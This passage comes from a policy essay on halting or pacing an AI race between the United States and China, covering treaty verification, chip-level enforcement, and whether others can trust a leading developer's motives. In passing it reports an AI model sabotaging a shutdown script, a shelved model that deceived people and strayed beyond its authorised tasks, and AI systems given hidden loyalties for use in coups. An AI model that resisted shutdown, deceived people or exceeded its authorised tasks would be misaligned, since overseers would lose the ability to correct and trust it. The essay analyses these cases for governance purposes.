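Inspectors might detect a secret 36-megawatt site from its electricity use alone. A 0.4-megawatt site would use about as much electricity as many ordinary buildings, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. They would also keep using their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Other countries would get security and access to AI services for permitted uses if they joined, and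 might face sanctions if they refused.

If a country openly broke the rules, the other members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. This might work against a small country. If the violator were China or the United States, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders, and the other would face much the same choice as if there were no treaty and it had discovered a rival's bid for dominance.

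Such a violator could also move fast, because its data centres would still be running. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them instead. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Keeping the chips and factories makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves less time to respond to a violation. Gan estimated that growing computing power could undo a planned three-year pause after about 19 months, and the halt under this treaty might have to last for decades.

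The treaty would end only when the danger had passed. The conditions for ending it might include years of success in making AI systems do what their developers intend, wide agreement on the methods, and a single development project under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that in the meantime the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. They consider this risk of abuse smaller than the existing risk that between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

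They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they see no political will to do so. They therefore propose building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors in data centres are expensive and may learn too much. Aarne and Petrie propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would move much of the checking into the equipment. Each AI chip would have a second chip beside it, the guarantee processor, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm that the AI chip had stayed within an agreed rule without revealing what else the chip had done. It could also enforce the rule by blocking forbidden work.

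Enforcing a treaty through the chips themselves could make it more stable than monitoring does. Under monitoring alone, a government that decides to break out has working chips from the first day. The other side may notice quickly, but governments have often hesitated over how to respond. If the chips enforce the rules, the government first has to defeat the protections on thousands of devices or manufacture new chips. If that took six months and were as easy to detect as the forbidden training itself, the response window in Gan's main example would grow from 12 months to 18, and the treaty would need a third less inspection. Each side would also have less reason to race out of fear, knowing that its rival could not start quickly.

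All this depends on rivals trusting the same device. China would worry about an American back door, and the United States about a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy is a joint design in which engineers from both sides must justify every choice. Another is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have it lock if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to conspire. The extra security might raise the overhead from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

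The factories would need watching as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident staff from each bloc, manufacturing machines that can make only the approved design, and random assignment of finished chips to independent testers. Testers would also examine perhaps one device in every thousand in great detail. Their chance of catching a fraud depends on its size:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
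|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Inspecting a sample of devices works well against a country that wants to train a large forbidden model, because it would need many compromised devices. Sampling works less well against a thief copying a finished model out of the system, who might need only one. Hardware enforcement is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than to containing a dangerous model once it exists.

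Governments would also have to agree on who may change the rules. If one bloc made the processors for the other's chips, it might be able to use them to shut the chips down, so Aarne and Petrie advise against that arrangement. They think a basic version of the whole system could spread fairly quickly, but very high assurance would take much longer. Millions of existing chips lack the mechanism, and a treaty would have to register or retire the powerful ones. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips and add tamper-resistant hardware as it matures.

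### When better methods replace chips

The main technical difficulty would remain even if inspectors found every chip. As researchers improve their algorithms, a model needs fewer operations to reach a given ability, so a limit on operations restricts what models can do less and less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table shows how quickly their limits could weaken at this rate and at two faster ones if research continued.

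| Operations needed fall each year by a factor of | Years until 10²⁴ operations match a model that takes 10²⁶ today | Years until 16 H100s could train that model in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ operations would not cover some capable models that already exist. R1 took only about 4% of that number, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5%. Both exceed the lower limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But at the slowest rate of progress in the table, developers could build equally good models within that lower limit after only about a year and a half.

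Governments also could not easily verify such a limit from a distance. Scher and colleagues could confidently estimate the computing power used to train only some well-known models, because they lacked public data on the others. If outsiders are unsure how much training went into models that anyone can use, they will probably know even less about secret ones.

Researchers usually have to test many ideas on chips before they find a good one, so a limit on computing power also slows the improvement of algorithms if it restricts experiments. Such a limit would lose effectiveness more slowly than the table suggests, but it would not affect a method that researchers had already discovered and kept secret.

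Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, expected the problem. The coalition could lower its limits as methods improve, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The drafters doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They would therefore also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Approved training runs could use only approved methods. If inspectors found a new method in an approved run, they would know that someone had been doing forbidden research.

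Scher and colleagues describe the research ban as regrettable but unavoidable, because a treaty that limited only chips would still let AI improve through better algorithms. The coalition would have some warning of gradual progress but might have none of a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power, and they concede that the treaty would fail if such an approach worked.

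The research ban is also the hardest part for inspectors to check. Forbidden training leaves traces in chip records and electricity bills, but a small team can develop a theory with very little equipment. The best evidence would usually come from someone on the team. Speaking up is much safer in some countries than in others, so a ban that relied mainly on whistleblowers would constrain an open society more than a closed one.

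Delaying the treaty makes inspection harder. The treaty focuses on training because its drafters want it in place before AI can do much AI research by itself. After that, models in an ordinary data centre could be doing AI research, so inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. Some large technology companies were already reporting in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial part of their code.

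### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, the critic of nuclear treaties, has extended her argument to AI with Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies obey. They think China would also gain from anything that slowed the leader, because it is behind in both chips and leading models. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules in its own favour.

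They do not think inspection could solve this. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no difference. Existing chip controls already have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations that had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

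Their historical warning is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered countries nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, while American companies go as fast as they can. Estimates they cite give the West's hold on these supplies a half-life of five to ten years. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains most of the material on verification.)

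Dodge and Hochberg's example of the versatile model shows that inspectors could not easily police how people use AI. It is a weaker objection to the treaty by Scher and colleagues, because that treaty limits training. Dodge and Hochberg also say that chips and electricity are not amenable to inspection, but their own policy would restrict access to chips, including those already sold, which requires finding out where the chips are. If the United States can track them against China's wishes, inspectors should find it easier to do so with China's formal consent.

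The smuggling cases are a better objection. Export controls can still slow China if some chips get through, but a treaty meant to prevent even one secret superintelligence project could fail if far fewer did. A few hundred missing chips could matter under a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations.

The claim that a slowdown favours China depends on the assumption that China would cheat. If both sides really stopped, China would remain behind. The United States would lose the chance to pull further ahead, but that loss matters less if the next stage of the race is dangerous for whoever gets there first.

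Dodge and Hochberg give evidence of that danger, citing tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of advanced AI is extremely important, but still recommend maximum speed. They never compare the risk of losing to China with the risk of losing control of the technology, though in the games described earlier, whether racing was worthwhile depended on that comparison. A reader who thinks the risk of losing control is large has little reason to accept their recommendation.

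Fujimoto and Benz (2026) made the opposite case earlier, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that nuclear treaties reduced the danger between bitter rivals and that military AI needs something similar. But they agree with the sceptics that current verification methods are inadequate. Inspectors could identify banned Soviet missiles by measuring neutrons, but no comparable instrument can show that an AI model will behave safely. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not produced tests that experts on all sides would accept.

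An inspected limit on AI can therefore be based on measured computing power, which is physical, but not yet on measurements of how dangerous a model is. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which rivals exchange information without accepting limits. Scher and colleagues would also start with such measures.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

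The United States and China have agreed to exchange information about AI. In September 2026 they discussed AI for the first time within their formal trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. Trump did not want new restrictions from the meeting and said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

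The United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They published nearly identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version called it AI.

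Nobody has publicly explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

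The US and Chinese governments planned the next round of their dialogue for November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month to advance the dialogue. He said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

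Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent reported a more specific agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

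It is less clear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still carried a note that the next round was due that month. Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The two countries have not capped training, agreed to count chips or allowed inspectors into each other's data centres. The incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agent accidentally broke into the other's computers. But each government decides what to report, so the channel offers no protection against a rival that wants to hide a project. The pledge about military decisions would be even harder to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely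 approved a machine's choice.

American policy is closer to Dodge and Hochberg's advice than to the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply, and that it is probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of its power to limit Chinese computing from outside, and any register of the world's AI chips will depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

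## Can others rely on the leader's motives?

The United States and China cannot inspect each other's data centres, and Scher and colleagues see no political will for the treaty that would allow it. If nobody can check compliance with a treaty and somebody will build the technology anyway, the best outcome may be for a careful and well-meaning party to build it first. That party could use its lead to work on safety, and its rivals would lose less by coming second to it.

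A leader's good intentions steady a race only if the followers believe in them. In the earlier example, a state gets 5 if it and its rival both race. If it holds back and loses, it gets 6 if the winner treats it well and 1 otherwise. If the follower thinks there is a probability *t* that the leader means well, the expected value of holding back is 6*t* + 1(1 − *t*), or 1 + 5*t*. That is better than racing only if *t* is above 80%. If losing to a well-meaning leader were worth 8 instead of 6, the threshold would fall to about 57%.

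### Drexler's strategy

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an expanded edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) explains why it matters who leads. Even the cruellest governments have needed people to grow food, make goods and fight. A state with assemblers and advanced AI could do without them, so it might get rid of them. Victory by an oppressive state could therefore be worse than ordinary conquest, in which the conqueror usually wants living subjects.

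Chapter 12 considers the ways to prevent this and rejects most of them.

| Strategy | Drexler's objection |
|---|---|
| Ban the research in democracies | The lead passes to a more repressive state |
| Negotiate a worldwide ban | Useful research leads to the dangerous kind in small steps, and inspectors could not rule out a hidden breakthrough |
| Enforce a ban by conquest | The conqueror would have to occupy nuclear powers, and might not restrain its own research |
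| Race ahead in secret | The Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could |
| Keep a balance of power | A lag of a single day could be fatal |
| Develop the technology jointly with the Soviet Union | Two equally armed sides would each still gain by shooting first |

Drexler concluded that the democracies should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution". They would do the first work on assemblers in sealed laboratories, keep the details secret, and use the time to build defences, while trying to look as harmless as possible. The institutions in charge would be open and slow to change their aims, offer the Soviet Union a part in the work, and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. Drexler thought that opponents would then see no advantage in attacking, even if they refused to cooperate. He admitted that staying ahead made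 it doubly hard to seem unthreatening.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known version of the argument as it applies to AI. According to Daily Maverick (2024), he argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the benefits of AI would come to nothing unless democracies prevailed, and that the West should use AI to make its defences unbreachable. He called the proposed alliance an "entente".

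In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei paid more attention to what the winners might do with their power. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

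The fullest plan is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Under his plan, democracies would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another. Other countries could join if they accepted the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

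By September, Amodei had decided that the leaders also needed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) weighs two errors, leaving AI to authoritarian governments and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic had responded by competing on safety as well as ability, but the speed of progress since the summer had convinced him that this was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. If he is right that the risk is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, a careful winner is safer than a careless one.

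Drexler and Amodei both rely on four conditions. The leader has to mean well, it has to keep meaning well when nobody can stop it, its lead has to last long enough for it to make the technology safe, and it has to know what to do about everyone else afterwards. If these conditions were independent and each was 80% likely, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Each would have to be about 95% likely for a follower to reach the 80% confidence it needs in the first example.

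### Well-meaning towards whom?

A leader can be sincere and still frighten its rivals, because its idea of a good outcome may not include them. For this reason, Drexler wanted the democracies to leave other governments in control of their own territory. Amodei, by contrast, favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", The Decoder reports.

A Chinese official who believed everything Amodei wrote would have good reason to fear an American victory. Ordinary people in China might do well under it, perhaps well enough to make losing worth 6 or 8 to them. But the officials decide whether China races, and they could expect to lose power. Proof of the leader's honesty would only confirm this. They could join the coalition instead, but they would first have to give up methods they may hope will keep them in office.

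Critics also doubt that the leader would be as good as the argument assumes. An essay in *Current Affairs* accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that had just invaded a sovereign country. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American security interests, regardless of its ethics.

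In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one. The question of control matters because a democratic government's good motives are no protection if its AI does not share them. It is hard for Amodei to answer, since he also warns that AI may escape human control.

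### What the companies have done

The front-runners are companies, so outsiders have to judge their motives mainly by their conduct. Some of that conduct is encouraging, such as Amodei's call for limits on his own industry while his company was ahead. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

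Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, due in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more than it should have and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI thus shelved a release over safety test results during a close race. The delay was short, however, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

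On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

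Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The three researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the harm extends beyond their case, because employees are often the only people who could warn outsiders that a company's public conduct is misleading.

Even good conduct can have a selfish explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown when it was winning the race and preparing to go public. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown that bound every company would also help the leader stay ahead. Other critics mention Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder, or accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition.

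A rough calculation shows how little such evidence may prove. Suppose a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit. If safety, it would shelve a badly behaved model 90% of the time; if profit, 60% of the time, because such a model could drive customers away. After the company shelves one, an outsider should raise the probability that it cares mainly about safety from 50% to 60%. That is well short of the 80% a follower needs, and it concerns only the company's present motives.

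### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the kind of lead that Drexler and Amodei want for democracies. It used that lead with some restraint. It did not use atomic bombs in war after Japan surrendered, and it offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan. Its stockpile also grew slowly at first. According to declassified government figures, it had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949.

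The United States also used the bomb to impress its rivals. In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch presented his plan, the US Navy and Army set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain. The ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs, but the government did not say so.

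Stalin began his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, about ten months before the Baruch Plan, without waiting to see how the Americans would behave. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon and was more worried that it would use its monopoly to get its way in disputes over the postwar world. A promise never to drop the bomb on the Soviet Union would not have removed that worry because, as in Fearon's account of preventive war, the weaker side feared the kind of peace it would have to accept.

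American secrecy had not helped. The two countries were still allies in July 1945, when President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

Britain raced too, although it did not fear an American attack. In 1944 President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war, but he died the following April. In 1946 Congress, where few members knew about the agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own. Roosevelt may have been sincere, but his goodwill did not bind his successors.

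Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a similar hypothetical contest among democracies over nanotechnology. In it, Japan is ahead, Europe watches its progress with hostility, and the United States uses its size and skill with software to catch up. Military planners on every side then study what a technologically superior power could do, and the results alarm them. If friendly democracies would not rely on each other's motives, a hostile autocracy is even less likely to rely on the leader's.

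The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union had a practical alternative to trusting the United States. It could reasonably expect to catch up within a few years, which a follower in a winner-take-all race might not be able to do.

### After the leader no longer needs anyone

Drexler thought democracies could handle the new power because they already live with something similar. Their governments can destroy continents and imprison or kill their own citizens, yet most people do not fear this, because the governments are "fairly tame and stable".

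But they are tame partly because they depend on so many people. A president who ordered the army to seize power would need thousands of officers and soldiers to obey. Drexler's own warning that oppressive states might no longer need their people also applies to a democracy whose leaders want to stay in office.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, removing the people who might refuse an illegal order. Somebody could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into computers.

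Amodei fears the same thing. He writes that a fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that professional soldiers may object to. He wants Congress to ban the use of such weapons inside the United States, and wants courts and lawmakers as well as commanders to oversee those used abroad, perhaps through an off switch. He also thinks that a citizen facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Companies need checks too, in his view, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

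Amodei, the best-known advocate of a democratic lead, concedes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the technology. This implies that others should not have to rely on the leader's motives alone. Past good behaviour is also weaker evidence of good motives when the leader still needs customers, allies and employees, because it then has selfish reasons to behave well.

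Some of the protections would also shorten the lead. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems so that no one group can use them against the others, but each additional group is another possible source of leaks to a rival. Drexler's early secrecy would protect the lead better, but fewer people would control the technology, at the time when outsiders knew least about what those people were doing.

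### How much safety a lead can buy

A leader with good intentions needs time to act on them. Gan estimates how much a pause would help in an illustrative scenario where the last stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and is extremely dangerous. If both countries race through it, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%.

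The leader gets most of the benefit by itself because its own programme causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of danger. In the model, a year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If the leader also moved the computing power it normally uses to improve its models into safety research, that figure would fall to about 11%.

This supports relying on a good leader for short pauses, where the leader alone could achieve nearly as much as a treaty would. The follower draws level after 12 months, so the leader cannot pause for longer without falling behind. A joint pause has no such limit, and if both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is only 7%.

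The benefit of stopping alone also depends on what the leader does during its pause. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers for the 12 months, the risk falls only from 80% to 71%, and the follower overtakes it. A company whose investors wanted it to keep earning might be tempted to do this. If the final stage of development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, stopping alone leaves the risk at 49% even if the leader pauses at the best moment.

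Today's leads may be too short for a full year's pause. By the earlier estimate, the best Chinese open-weight model might need only about six months to catch up. Six months of concentrated safety research would reduce the later danger to about 33%, while twelve months would reduce it to 11%. A single American company has even less time, because its domestic rivals are almost level with it. The United States could use its lead only if the government made all of its companies pause together.

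Measures that slow the follower would give the leader more time. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months without losing its lead, and cuts the risk from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter allows a pause of 13.5 months and cuts the risk to 24%. These results support Amodei's case for better security and tighter chip controls, though such measures may also make the follower more suspicious.

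### When caution makes things worse

A leader can also take the wrong precautions. Gan tests two rules that a government might impose on its own companies. One caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, forcing developers to slow down whenever they would exceed the cap. The other makes them do their research with AI models that are several months old.

| Rule for the leader | Risk from the leader, ignoring the follower | Global risk with the follower racing | Part of the global risk that comes from the follower |
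|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% | 13 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47 points |
| Research with older models | 68% | 87% | 36 points |

Both rules raise the global risk, although a regulator who considered only domestic companies would think they worked. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which faces no such rule, time to catch up. Two very dangerous programmes then run at once, and for longer.

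Slowing down steadily from the start works better. If the leader cuts the share of its computing power used to improve its models from 50% to 5%, and raises the share for safety research from 5% to 25%, the global risk falls to 41%. If it cuts the share for improving models to 0.85%, the risk rises again, to 67%, because the follower has much longer to cause a disaster. A leader with good motives therefore also needs good judgement about its rival.

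### What does the winner do next?

All these figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Gan suggests that the winner might end it with a defensive intervention, but the model does not include details of what that would involve. If the follower's programme also finishes, the results are very different.

| What the countries do | Risk if the danger ends with the first finisher | Risk if the follower also finishes |
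|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the model, the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate, so its programme remains dangerous even after a long pause. A year of caution by the leader therefore achieves very little unless the leader can make the follower stop or become more careful. For instance, if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, the 94% would fall to 47%.

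The writer Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who want the United States to beat China to AGI what the United States would do after winning. China would then know that AGI was possible and have an urgent reason to build its own, which it might do within a year. The United States could use that year to hack Chinese AI projects, or ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could also share its AI with China, or do nothing and enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Advocates of racing rarely say which option they would choose, or why they expect a future government to choose it.

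Some of these plans conflict with the idea of a well-meaning leader. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival to prevent a catastrophe might start one, but a government that held back for decent reasons might do nothing, which in Gan's scenario leaves a 94% risk even after a year's pause. The follower has to consider both possibilities. The more determined the winner is to stop the follower from building a second superintelligence, the less its good motives will reassure the follower.

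Gwern sees the same failure in the Manhattan Project. Once its leaders realised they had no real competitor, they should have asked what would follow from building an atomic bomb. Building one ensured that the Soviet Union would want its own. John von Neumann's proposal to bomb the Soviets at once might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but no American government would have adopted it.

Amodei proposes to make his coalition so attractive that other countries join, and to contain and outcompete those that refuse. That might work over decades, but it leaves open what the coalition would do about a nuclear power that refused to join and was a year away from its own superintelligence.

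Drexler's more complete answer was that the leader would build "active shields", automated defences that protect every country and threaten none. His example was a system in space that would shoot down any large flight of missiles, whoever launched it. No general would control it day to day. With shields against the new weapons as well, the leader would not have to stop its rivals' research, because neither an attack nor an accident could do much harm.

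Nobody knows how to build such a shield against superintelligence. A rival would also have to believe that the shield worked the same way for both sides. A builder with a secret way to switch it off could launch missiles while its rival's nuclear deterrent was useless. Drexler therefore proposed that other countries inspect the key designs, components and stages of production.

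## Can a leader make its promises believable?

Drexler wanted other countries to inspect his shields because the builder's word would not have been enough. Followers act on what they believe about a leader, so they will race against a well-meaning leader they distrust just as they would against a hostile one, and may let a hostile leader win without a contest if they trust it. In the earlier example, a follower would hold back only if it was at least 80% sure that the leader meant well.

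### What makes a concession convincing

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they are working for the benefit of humanity, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* A company that cared only about profit would make the same claim, because doing so requires no sacrifice. Outsiders therefore cannot use the claim to tell which companies mean it.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states can benefit from costly signals, which are concessions that a party makes to show it can be trusted. A concession reassures only if a party with bad motives would probably not make it. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

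A sacrifice alone is not enough to make a leader's promise believable. Suppose a follower thinks the leader is equally likely to be well-meaning or hostile. If the follower races, either type of leader gets a payoff of 5. If the follower holds back, a well-meaning leader gets 10 and a hostile one gets 12, because the hostile leader uses its victory to dominate.

| What the leader does to win trust | Well-meaning leader's payoff if it works | Hostile leader's payoff if it works | Who would do it | Chance that a leader who does it means well |
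|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise | 10 | 12 | Both | 50% |
| Gives away 4 | 6 | 8 | Both | 50% |
| Gives away 6 | 4 | 6 | Only a hostile leader | 0% |
| Gives up something it would need to dominate | 8 | 4 | Only a well-meaning leader | 100% |

A large gift is counterproductive here, because the hostile leader has more to gain from being trusted and will give up more to get that trust. The last concession works because the hostile leader loses 8 by making it, while the well-meaning one loses only 2.

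Real concessions seldom distinguish trustworthy leaders from hostile ones so clearly. If every trustworthy leader and one hostile leader in four made the last concession, seeing it would raise the follower's confidence from 50% to 80%, the minimum it needs. If the follower had started at 20%, its confidence would reach 80% only if at most one hostile leader in sixteen made the concession.

Kydd's case is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union, so it needed those tanks only if it planned to invade Western Europe.

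Theorists disagree about how often such a concession is available. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), some think states have to assume the worst about each other, while others think a benign state can always find a concession that is large enough to convince but not too risky to make. The second view is weaker in a winner-take-all race, where a concession large enough to convince the follower might also let it win.

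Followers can also make a leader's cooperation less informative by rewarding it. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that if a state rewards every cooperative act, hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate too, so their cooperation reveals less about their motives. A follower may have to choose between getting good behaviour now and learning the leader's motives.

### A promise to help a safer rival

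In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

This is a promise about what OpenAI would do if it were behind. If the leader believed the promise, it could be more careful, because in the Armstrong model the leader cuts precautions only when a hostile runner-up is close. If OpenAI had no way to break the promise, making it would also be good evidence of low enmity, since a company that badly wanted to win would not bind itself that way. But AGI seemed far off in 2018, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was close enough to building it and safe enough to deserve help, so a company with no intention of stepping aside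 could have made the same promise.

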